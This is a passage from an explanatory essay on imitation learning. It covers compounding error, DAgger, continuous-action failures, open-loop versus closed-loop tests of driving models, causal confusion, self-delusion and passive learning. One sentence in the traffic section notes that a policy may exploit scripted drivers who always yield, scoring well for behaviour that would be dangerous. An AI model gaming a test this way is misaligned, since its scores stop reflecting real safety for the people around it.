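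Experts outside the learner's policy class are easy to find. A linear controller working from 475 pixels is unlikely to reproduce how a human plays Super Tux Kart. The Super Mario expert could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, while the learner had only a description of the screen and some recent history. A human driver hears sirens and remembers the previous junction, but a network that receives single camera images can do neither, however large it is.

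Foster and colleagues also describe tasks where an interactive expert helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one two-step task, the expert's behaviour at the first step is so complicated that copying it takes a great many recordings, but any mistake there is easy to correct at the second. A learner restricted to recordings has to copy the complicated behaviour, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction from a handful of runs.

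#### Walking figures and brackets

The experiments used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions. For Walker2d, the researchers trained an expert network by reinforcement learning and recorded it. For BeamRider, they used an existing expert network. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep the expert's total the same, so the theory predicted that the learner's shortfall would not grow with the horizon. The shortfall stayed about level in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

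The shortfall did grow with the horizon in a task where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complicated policy, and they found that the size of the expert network's weights also rose with the horizon. Both increases were mild in a simple driving game on a grid. The explanation fits the theory, but weight size is only a rough measure of how much there is to learn.

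These experiments can't settle the dispute about human experts. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert, with the weights reset, so that the policy class would contain the expert. The experts were also made deterministic by always taking the most probable or the average action. The experiments therefore confirm that errors need not compound when the assumptions hold, but they don't show how often the assumptions hold on a road.

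Whether an open-loop score predicts how well a learner performs when it acts can depend on which score one computes. In Walker2d with 500 steps and 500 recordings, the logarithmic loss on held-out recordings closely tracked the reward the learner earned. When the researchers trained with squared error instead, some policies had nearly the same held-out loss but earned quite different rewards.

### When actions are continuous

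A learner that picks one of nine joystick actions can match the expert exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle almost never does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner sees n exact samples of a suitably gentle curve. The learner can estimate the rest of the curve to within about 1/n, yet the expected share of new points on which its answer is exactly right is zero. If every mismatch counts as an error, its error rate is 100%, so ε and q both equal 1 and the guarantees built on them are useless.

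Measuring errors by their size makes sense if small ones fade, as they do in many physical systems. A ball in a bowl, for example, rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. Simchowitz and colleagues call a system stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially with time. They prove that imitation can make errors grow exponentially even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

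The proof centers on two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. Each has two coordinates, x and y. In the relevant recordings, the expert keeps x at 0, so the data show how the expert responds to y but not how it would respond to x. Both systems return to rest if left alone, but one does so only because of an interaction between x and y, which the expert's response to y cancels. A learner that copies this response also cancels the interaction, so its response to x has to keep the system stable.

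Let the learner's response to a deviation x be a·x. With one choice of numbers in their construction, x changes at each step as follows:

drifting system: new x = (1.2 + a) · x

swinging system: new x = (a − 0.95) · x

A deviation dies out only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. This requires a to lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in the drifting system and between −0.05 and 1.95 in the swinging one, so no single value works for both. Each expert acts in only one system and can use a value that suits it, −1.2 in the drifting system or 0.95 in the swinging one. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Its best compromise is −0.125, with which a deviation grows by 7.5% per step in either system, or nearly 1,400-fold in 100 steps. To supply the initial deviation, Simchowitz and colleagues start some runs in another region, where the expert's action follows a curve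 that the learner can only approximate.

The general theorem covers every "simple" policy, meaning one that depends only on the present situation, responds smoothly to it, and adds either no random noise or the same noise everywhere. For some problem in the family, such a policy's error in use is at least on the order of 1.05^T times the error a good learner can achieve on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. This holds for any training method that relies on the recordings alone and returns a simple policy, including offline reinforcement learning, which also uses recorded rewards. If the system may be unstable and has enough dimensions, the factor becomes 2^T and applies to every policy, simple or not.

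Simchowitz and colleagues then ran common methods on a simulated version of the stable system. As they trained a network by behaviour cloning, its loss on held-out recordings fell, but it performed worse in use. The training checkpoint with the best static score was one of the worst policies. Random actions did better in the long run than any of the learned policies, since the system damps random pushes by itself. The researchers built this system to be difficult, so the result shows that such a reversal can happen in a stable system, but not how often it does.

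#### Chunks, memory and better data

Robot developers already use policies that are not simple in this sense. In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before observing again. A diffusion policy refines random numbers into an action over many small steps, which lets it represent several ways of doing a task. Developers usually use one because human demonstrators differ in their methods. In the tests on the hard system, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning even though the expert had a single method, and running it in chunks of four or eight actions improved it further.

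Chunking reduces the number of decisions, so 100 steps in chunks of eight need only 13. Simchowitz and colleagues instead explain its success here by the system's stability. While a chunk is running, the policy does not respond to its own deviation, so the system has time to damp it. That would not help on an unstable system, and a long chunk also delays the response to a pedestrian. They describe their evidence for these methods as preliminary.

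Their toy example shows why it can help to go beyond the class of simple policies. Suppose a deviation is multiplied at each step by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which but can add any correction. A fixed linear response that cancels the deviation in one case more than doubles it in the other. But a policy that alternates between the corrections for the two cases brings the deviation to exactly zero within two steps, whichever case is true. A policy with memory can do the same by comparing its correction with the result, then using the right correction from then on.

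Better data can make such devices unnecessary. If the expert's own runs are spread out enough at every step, for example because noise keeps pushing the expert off the ideal path, the recordings contain the responses that are missing in the hard construction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning then does worse than the expert by an amount that grows only linearly with the horizon. The proof requires the system to be stable under the expert's control, though not on its own, and the learner's error on the recordings to be small already. ALVINN's shifted camera images served the same purpose.

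But more variety is not always better. Belkhale and colleagues show that when demonstrations are limited, extra noise can spread them so thinly that the learner ends up further from any recorded situation. They also found, in several sets of human demonstrations, that policies often did worse when people acted less consistently in similar situations. Variety is useful when the demonstrations include the expert going off course and then recovering in a consistent way. Five drivers who each steer differently down the middle of the lane add inconsistency without showing how to recover.

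### When errors compound

Behaviour cloning failed on the kart track and worked in Walker2d, although in both tasks every action changes what the learner sees next. Feedback is therefore necessary for compounding error but not sufficient. Feedback can also be weak, as it was when Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on handwritten words. Their program reads one letter at a time and uses its previous answer to help predict the next, but only 26 of its 154 input values depended on that answer. Behaviour cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%, a much smaller gain than on the kart track, where DAgger learned to stay on the track and behaviour cloning fell off.

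The kart and the walking figure probably gave different results because their policy classes and training data differed. The kart's linear controller could not copy its human expert exactly, so some error remained no matter how many laps it was trained on, and those laps covered the same narrow strip of track. The walker's network could in principle copy its expert perfectly, so more recordings could make a disagreement anywhere in a run arbitrarily rare. Walker2d also has continuous actions, so continuous actions alone do not make errors explode. For that to happen, the data must also have a gap at a point where a wrong response makes deviations grow.

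The results suggest that errors compound when the learner keeps making them, they lead to situations the data do not cover, its responses there enlarge the deviation, and many steps remain. An engineer can estimate how often the learner errs from held-out recordings, and can examine how widely the recordings are spread. Whether the learner's responses enlarge a deviation is harder to find out. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors stay in proportion if the system is stable with the learner in control, but recordings of the expert in control cannot show whether it is, so somebody has to let the learner act to find out.

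## Open-loop and closed-loop tests of driving systems

Driving is the clearest place to check whether static scores predict an agent's behavior, because engineers can give the same network an open-loop test and then a closed-loop one, usually in a simulator.

The usual open-loop test has two weaknesses. It covers only situations that a human driver reached, which breaks the i.i.d. assumption. It also measures how closely the network matches the human driver, whereas a passenger cares about arriving without a crash. Engineers can replace that metric without letting the network drive.

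### Forty-five networks in a simulated town

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tried to remedy both in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a simulator with streets, traffic and pedestrians, by copying an automated driver that had access to the exact map and the position of every car. Each network turned a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command into a steering angle, while the automated driver controlled the throttle and brake. The networks differed in depth, loss function and training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. At up to 11 points during training, the team scored each network on recorded driving and then had it drive 25 trips. The main results come from a town and weather absent from the training data.

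Squared steering error on the recordings was a poor guide to the share of trips completed. Among the half of the results with the lowest recorded error, the correlation had a strength of 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out the worst half usually weakens a correlation, so the test probably separates good networks from terrible ones better than 0.39 suggests, but a developer picking a network is choosing among the good ones.

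Changing the recorded situations raised the correlation most. When the recordings included stretches where random noise had pushed the car off course, the correlation rose to 0.54. With images from two extra cameras, pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, it reached 0.77. These sideways views resemble what a car sees after it has turned out of line. Changing the error measure also helped, even on the plain front-camera recordings. Absolute error gave a correlation of 0.61, and counting how often the network confused left, right and straight on gave 0.65. The team was surprised that adding up errors over successive steps, a rough estimate of how far the car would drift, brought no improvement.

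Two of the networks had similar average errors on the recordings, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of its trips. Their steering signals looked similar, except that the first network made a large, brief error in a turn. Such an error barely changes an average over thousands of frames.

Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether a developer could find the best driver by choosing the network with the lowest error on recorded data. They made 12 comparisons, each among two to four variants of a network. The variant with the lowest squared error was the best driver in six comparisons, while guessing would be right in about four. Using an error measure that tolerates larger misses in sharper turns identified the best driver in ten, though this may slightly overstate how well the measure works, because the team tried several measures on the same networks.

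The closed-loop results did not fully agree with one another either. The average share of the route covered had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions.

### Scoring the consequences of a plan

Most newer driving models output a plan for the car's path over the next few seconds, and a separate controller steers the car along it. The traditional open-loop score for a plan is displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. This score can be misleading even for a single plan. It penalises a plan for giving a parked van slightly more room than the human did, while a plan that clips the kerb may have an error of only 30 centimetres.

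*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts two earlier results. Dauner and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving performance. In that year's contest on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from real driving logs, the method ranked first in open loop drove poorly in closed loop. Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a small network using the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, could match the best displacement scores on another data set.

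NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, keeps the recorded situations but replaces the yardstick. A model receives one recorded moment and plans four seconds of driving. The benchmark then works out what would happen if the car followed the plan while all other traffic moved as it did in the recording:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC drops to zero if the car causes a collision, and DAC drops to zero if it leaves the drivable area. TTC measures safe time to collision, C measures comfort and EP measures progress along the route. A perfectly safe and comfortable plan with an EP of 0.8 scores 0.92, but a plan that ends on the sidewalk scores 0 whatever its other scores. The model never receives the result of its own plan as input, so NAVSIM is still an open-loop test.

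Wang and colleagues compared such scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. They took all the numbers from published papers and measured agreement with a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two tests rank the methods in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

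The paper reports a rank correlation (ρ) of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven methods, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Lower error is better, so a perfect predictor would have a ρ of −1. Ranking the seven methods from the paper's own table gives a weaker ρ of −0.14. The correlation between NAVSIM score and driving score was 0.90 across eight methods (p = 0.002).

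Those samples are very small. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98, and the one around −0.36 from about −0.9 to 0.6, so the data do not rule out that displacement error is a good predictor. The two comparisons also use different scoring rules, with slow driving lowering the driving score only in the first, and they share only three methods. Displacement error ranks those three in reverse order and NAVSIM ranks them correctly, but a random ordering of three methods has a one in six chance of being correct.

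Caution is also warranted because the methods differ in their cameras, networks and training data. Repeated runs of one model on Bench2Drive can differ by about five points, and most published scores come from a single run. Eight methods that range from weak to strong can also produce a high rank correlation even if the test can't distinguish methods with similar performance.

SafeDrive had the best safety scores of the eight methods on NAVSIM and ranked third overall, but it ranked only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which NAVSIM hardly penalises, but their data fit this explanation poorly. The scoring rules used for these eight methods exclude slow driving from the driving score, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the methods that overtook it on Bench2Drive.

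### Turns that models plan well and drive badly

A correlation of overall scores doesn't show which manoeuvres a model gets wrong. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests only one, the right-angle turn at a junction. It collects 269 turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings and render the camera view from the car's current position. A model fails a turn if it causes a collision, leaves the road, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Collisions caused by others do not count.

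The team tested six published models. For the four that have a NAVSIM score, 86% to 95% of plans succeeded on the samples that contain a turn. In closed loop, the six models passed an average of 36% of the turns, even though the success rule was more lenient.

| Model | NAVSIM score (version 2) | Turns passed, AlpaSim (%) | Turns passed, Odyssey (%) | Turns passed, HUGSIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
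| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| UniAD | none | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

Among the four models with a NAVSIM score, the one with the highest score passed the fewest turns on AlpaSim, and the one with the lowest passed the most. The order is different on HUGSIM, but its turns come from only 22 places and most differences between models are within the margin of error. Traffic was seldom the problem, since the car hit no other vehicle in about nine out of ten failed turns.

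NAVSIM misses the problem because its samples require few decisions from the model. In about half of them the car is already turning, and nearly every plan continues the turn. At the start of a turn, a plan that goes straight may still be on the road four seconds later and can score almost as well as one that turns. Removing the route from garage's input changed its NAVSIM score by less than half a point, but it passed 7 to 29 percentage points fewer turns in closed loop. So replacing displacement error with a better metric did not make up for testing only in situations the human driver encountered.

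#### Eight starts and a rotation of four degrees

To find out where the turns go wrong, Gao and colleagues tested each HUGSIM turn from eight starts. The basic start puts the car 25 metres before the junction. Six others move it half a metre to either side, rotate it three degrees either way, or make it one metre per second faster or slower. The last puts it 40 metres before the junction. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on between 23% and 41% of the turns.

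The models mostly corrected a bad start before it could grow into a bad turn. Errors in heading and speed had disappeared by ten metres before the junction, though part of the sideways offset usually remained. When a failing run was paired with a passing run of the same turn, the failing car had the larger heading error in roughly half of the pairs before the junction, and in 82% of them five metres past the junction entry.

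This comparison shows where the runs diverge but not what causes the failure, so the team chose turns that a model normally passes and rotated the car by four degrees at the junction entry. When the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, garage failed 3 of 17 turns and the team's own policy failed 5 of 27. WA-JEPA was unaffected by this rotation but failed 14 of 44 turns when the car pointed outwards. As a control, the team moved the car five centimetres sideways, which caused only one failure in 176 runs. This suggests that disturbing the car does not in itself cause failures, but position could still matter, since a car rotated by four degrees moves five centimetres sideways within its first metre.

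The opposite intervention corrected the plans on turns that a model had failed. Before the controller received each plan, the team rotated it to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human's path, typically by one or two degrees. With this correction, 36 of 71 failed turns succeeded. When the team rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction, only three did. No car could use this correction on the road, because it depends on knowing the human's path, but it shows that correcting a small, consistent steering error was enough to fix about half of these failures.

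#### Compounding error without a long drift

The theory of compounding error predicts part of this. Inside junctions, the path garage planned strayed more than a metre from the human driver's on 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached itself, so policy-induced shift made its plans worse.

But in a typical failed turn, the first wrong plan came when the car was 0.2 to 0.5 metres from the human's path, while cars that completed their turns were typically 0.8 metres away. Distance from the training data therefore did not decide the outcome. The models corrected most errors on the approach, and most models handled straight roads well. In the failed turns, the model corrected a small heading error inside the junction too little. Gao and colleagues could not determine why, and since the harmful direction differs between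 models, there may be several reasons.

They also checked other explanations on small sets of turns. Giving the turn command earlier, planning more often and replacing simulated images with real ones made little difference. They left open whether some cars enter the junction too fast.

### Training that repaired the turns, and training that did not

If a model corrects too little in situations its own actions led to, training on those situations should help. Gao and colleagues tested this on openpilot, open-source software that keeps a car in its lane and was not designed for turns at junctions. They left its vision network unchanged and retrained the layers after it, which hold 5% of the parameters.

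As shipped, the model passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. After offline training on human driving logs, it passed 51%. The team then trained it in closed loop with DAgger. The policy drove in AlpaSim, and a program with access to the map labelled each situation the policy reached with a path back to the lane. After this stage, the pass rate rose to 76%. Over both stages, the pass rate also rose in the two simulators where the policy never trained, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM.

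DAgger's labels account for only part of the rise from 51% to 76%. The closed-loop stage also trained the policy for longer, used a rule-based program to set the speed, and penalised plans that came too close to the road edge. Removing the labelled samples from the policy's own driving lowered the share of turns it passed by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the simulator, while removing the speed program made little difference.

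*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about the same policy, gives the causes of failure across all 433 AlpaSim test scenes. The closed-loop stage cut the number of scenes in which the car left the road or the route from 56 to 16, but the number with a front-end collision stayed at 15. One would expect this pattern if the labels caused the improvement, because they corrected only the car's path and never included slowing down.

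The policy still failed a quarter of the AlpaSim turns and about half of the others. The next remedy was recovery data, an approach that goes back to ALVINN's shifted images. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020), such artificial deviations have been enough to stop errors accumulating in lane-keeping. Gao and colleagues pushed the simulated car off its line at junctions, labelled the path back and continued training. The policy then recovered on 23 of 27 turns with a deliberate push, while a control trained for equally long without new data recovered on 14.

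After the extra training, the policy did no better than the control on turns without a push in any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 points lower. It had learned to rely on the navigation system's route, which on Odyssey is often metres away from the lane. Of 12 Odyssey turns that it had driven cleanly before the extra training, it managed only two afterwards, but 11 when the team supplied an accurate route.

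The team created recovery data by adding errors to the route during training. Two versions trained with this data, each repeated from three starting networks, gained eight to nine points on Odyssey, but the gain came mostly from longer training. A control trained for as many steps without the new data scored nine points higher than one trained for half as long, and no version with recovery data was clearly better than the longer control. With only the shorter control, the team would have credited the gain to the recovery data.

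These results suggest that the situations engineers choose for a policy can differ from those it gets into by itself, even when both involve a car a few degrees off course. But the results are for one model, and the long control exists for only one of its three starting networks, so they don't show that recovery data are useless elsewhere.

### When a lower loss does mean fewer failures

The strongest evidence in favour of open-loop scores comes from a Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). The researchers trained models of increasing size, all with the same simple architecture, to predict how road users will move. The data set contained 500,000 hours of driving, according to Waymo's *scaling laws in autonomous driving* (2025). As in language models, the prediction error fell as a power law of the computing power used in training, so each doubling reduced the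 error by a similar factor.

The team then gave every model the same small amount of further training to follow a route, and let it drive. The number of failures followed the same kind of curve. Wang and colleagues quote its form as

failures = a · Cᵇ + K

where C is the computing power, b is negative, and K is a number of failures that remains however large the model becomes. The Waymo researchers conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They note that studies with less encouraging results had compared different models, while theirs changed only the scale of one.

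*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern for data. Researchers trained policies on increasing numbers of recorded scenes and let them drive in GPUDrive, another simulator. For behaviour cloning, collisions and departures from the road fell along a smooth curve and levelled off at around 20,000 scenes.

This is useful evidence for a company scaling up one design, which can expect failures to keep falling if the loss does. But any two quantities that decline with computing power will track each other, so the company can't use this result to predict which of two equally large networks will drive better when one has a slightly lower loss. Codevilla and colleagues examined that choice. Their networks differed in training data and loss function as well as size, and any of these can change how a network behaves off the human driver's path without much effect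 on its error along that path.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected models that predict other road users' movements to separate planning programs. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases versions of the prediction models with up to 86% fewer parameters led to driving that was as good or better. One reason the researchers give is that a planner also needs predictions that stay consistent from one moment to the next, which accuracy at single moments does not measure.

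### Traffic that does not react

The quality of a closed-loop test depends on how realistically the simulated world responds to the car. In many simulators, the camera view changes as the tested car steers, but the other vehicles replay a recording and don't react to it.

AlpaSim replays other vehicles as recorded, so if the tested car brakes more cautiously than the human did, the car behind it can't slow down in response and often runs into it. Gao and colleagues exclude collisions that replayed vehicles cause, along with some contacts in queues, which removes up to a third of the AlpaSim turns for some models. Replay can also hide faults. Wang and colleagues describe a lane change that narrowly cuts in front of another vehicle. In a replay, the other vehicle continues as recorded and may just miss the car, whereas a real driver might brake hard or swerve.

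HUGSIM adds scripted vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers to hit the tested car. Gao and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives, which scored 0.88 out of 1 in scenarios without added vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them, because a replayed drive can't react to the added vehicles. The overall score largely measures how a model copes with vehicles scripted to hit it. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns and garage 51%.

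In Bench2Drive, the other vehicles respond to the tested car, but their responses are programmed. A policy may learn to exploit drivers who always give way, and so score well for behavior that would be dangerous around human drivers. The same problem arises when developers test conversational agents with simulated users. CARLA's images also come from a game engine. Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of their study because a policy can overfit to its visual style and its few scripted scenes.

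Photorealistic simulators do not remove that risk. Five of the models in the *LaWanle* comparison, including the retrained openpilot, had each been trained or had results reported by their developers on one of the three simulators. On average, they passed 64% of the turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two. Results also depend on the controller that follows the model's plans. When the team replaced Odyssey's controller with one similar to AlpaSim's, the retrained policy passed only 6 of 12 turns that it had driven cleanly before. The team also had to repair faults in the simulators, including a HUGSIM controller that misread the heading it was supposed to follow.

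## Learning by watching and learning by acting

A recording of an expert shows what the expert did but rarely why, and a network trained on it can learn the wrong reason. It may then fail even in familiar situations, before any drift has begun. A larger recording of the same kind often does not help, because it also lacks the information needed to correct the mistake.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians. The first network shows causal confusion, which means that it relies on something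 that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

A held-out test misses the problem. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes five times for 30 frames each, and the light follows the pedal with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each braking episode and on the first frame after it. That makes ten errors, or 99% accuracy. The rule would score about the same on new recordings of this driver, even with ten times as many of them. But a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because only braking can turn on the light.

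De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two control tasks, MountainCar (getting a weak car out of a valley) and Hopper (making a one-legged figure hop), and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, two networks with the same architecture learned from the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action. In the games, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the network without the previous action approached the expert's score, while the other needed many more to do as well or never did. In Pong, the network with the previous action had a lower held-out loss but also a lower game score, so anyone using a static test to choose between the two would have chosen the worse player.

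Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019) found a similar reversal on the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and de Haan and colleagues reprint their figures. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But when the networks drove, the one with the path covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied so much that their error ranges overlap. De Haan and colleagues attribute the reversal to causal confusion. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that a weaving car's recent path is unlike those in the training data, which could cause errors even in a network that had learned the correct causes of the driver's actions.

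*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the clearest evidence comes from tasks where researchers added a misleading cue themselves. It focuses instead on a common case that arises naturally, in which a network that receives several recent observations learns to repeat the expert's last action. When an expert acts smoothly, the last action is nearly always a good prediction of the next one.

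A few trials can reveal which inputs caused the expert's actions, which recordings alone may not show. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, let it perform the task with different subsets, and recorded the total reward of each run. The 30 numbers that describe a Pong screen have over a billion subsets, so they estimated each input's contribution separately instead of trying every subset. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of runs were enough to find the right inputs. A second version of the method questions the expert instead of measuring rewards. DAgger needed hundreds of the expert's answers to match this version in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. The second version did not work on the Atari games.

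Later methods need less interaction. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies misleading inputs by choosing the state in which a system starts. This requires neither expert queries nor reward measurements, but the paper tests it only on two simple control systems. *GABRIL* (2025) directs the network to the relevant parts of the image using records of where a human player looked.

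### Treating one's own action as evidence

In the driving example, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. The hazard is a confounder, a factor that influences two other things. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses hidden confounders to explain both causal confusion and self-delusion, the error of treating one's own action as evidence about the world. In self-delusion, the confounder is something the expert knows but the imitator does not.

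In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

The model is excellent at predicting the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

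P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

When the model chooses for itself, it still gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks at random, say box 1. If the program adds this choice to the history as though the expert had made it, the same formula leads the model to predict a prize with certainty. It would make the same prediction after picking box 2. The correct probability is still one half, because a random guess gives no information about where the prize is.

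The mistake is to condition on the action when the model should intervene. Conditioning on "box 1 opened" means looking only at cases in which that happened in the recorded way, with an expert who knew the answer. Intervening means working out what follows if something else sets the action, without the knowledge that normally lies behind it. The usual notation for this is do():

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = ½

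More records do not help, because every record shows an expert finding a prize. Even a million of them would support the false conclusion that anyone who opens a box will find a prize. To get the right answer, we must know that the prize's location determined the expert's choice. If choosing a box instead caused someone to put the prize in it, the data could look exactly the same, and conditioning would be correct.

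#### Growing more confident after losing

Opening the box reveals the error at once, but the error can last when feedback is noisy. Ortega and colleagues show this with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines, or "arms", without knowing each one's chance of paying out. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time.

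Suppose an imitator tries arm 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so the imitator should lower its estimate that arm 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. But if it treats its own choice as the expert's, it also counts the choice as evidence for arm 3, because the expert picks an arm six times as often when that arm is best. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds that arm 3 is best, and the estimate rises to 33%.

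This continues over further tries. A bad arm typically pays out once in four tries, and that result should divide its odds against each other arm by 9. If the imitator also counts its own four choices as evidence, it multiplies the odds by 144 instead.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 tries for each method. When the imitator conditioned on its own actions, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of those, it chose arm 3 for the last 18 tries, although that arm rarely gave a reward. When it treated its actions as interventions, it chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten tries in every run. Three runs can only illustrate the difference, but the odds above explain it.

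#### When self-delusion matters

A language model's output also becomes part of its next input. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but the assistant later repeats the guess because it conditions on its own earlier sentence as it would on any other evidence.

This matters less when the agent's observations reveal more of what the expert knew. If a camera image plainly shows which task the robot is to perform, the effect is negligible. But if the expert relied on something the imitator cannot observe, a larger network or more recordings will not remove the error. The guarantee Foster and colleagues proved for plain copying does not cover this case, because it requires a policy class that contains the expert, and no policy without access to the prize's location can do what the expert does.

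Ortega and colleagues' remedy resembles DAgger, but the expert who supplies the right actions knows the hidden facts, and the agent's own actions stay in the history. Over many tasks, the agent learns that its own past actions carry no information about the hidden facts. Recordings alone cannot provide this training, because they offer no guidance once the agent departs from the recorded actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a more optimistic account of combining recordings with training on the agent's own actions. A model can learn the rules of a game or the grammar of a language from recordings, which takes a lot of data, and then lose the delusion with a short period of such training.

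### The tandem experiment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and does not need to copy an expert. But how well it learns can still depend on who chose the actions in its data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) showed this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents in pairs. The design comes from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

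In the computer version, both agents learn to play an Atari game. Each has a network that estimates the future reward of every possible action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The active agent plays, and both networks train on its experience, with the same examples in the same order. The networks differ only in their random starting weights. Training lasts 200 million steps of the game. After every million steps, each agent plays alone so that the researchers can compare scores.

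The passive agent did far worse in most cases. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of situations, averaged across 57 games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, and much less similar for the others.

Suppose both networks overrate an action that the active agent has rarely tried. The active agent will soon take it and do badly, and the next round of training will lower its estimate. The passive agent's preferences don't affect the data, so nothing corrects its estimate unless the active agent happens to try the same action.

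In a variant called the forked tandem, one agent first learned to play well, and its weights were then copied into the passive agent. The original, now frozen, kept playing, and the copy trained on the data this generated. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance collapsed quickly, even though it had started as a good player and was training on data from its own initial policy.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, which trains a network towards targets based partly on its own estimates, so its errors can compound. Training the passive network on the active network's targets stopped it from overrating actions but only slightly narrowed the gap in scores. The collapse also occurred in the forked experiment when the copy learned directly from the rewards that followed each action, without bootstrapping. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem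 worse but is not its main cause.

The other two causes, gaps in the data and wrong estimates of what is missing, work together. The passive agent did better when the active one took more random actions, which added more of the rarely chosen actions to the data. It also did better when it shared most of its layers with the active network, which limited how far their estimates could differ. With four of the five layers shared, it played about as well as the active agent. Training it longer on the same data made it worse.

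The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from games it had played itself, and disappeared at 50%.

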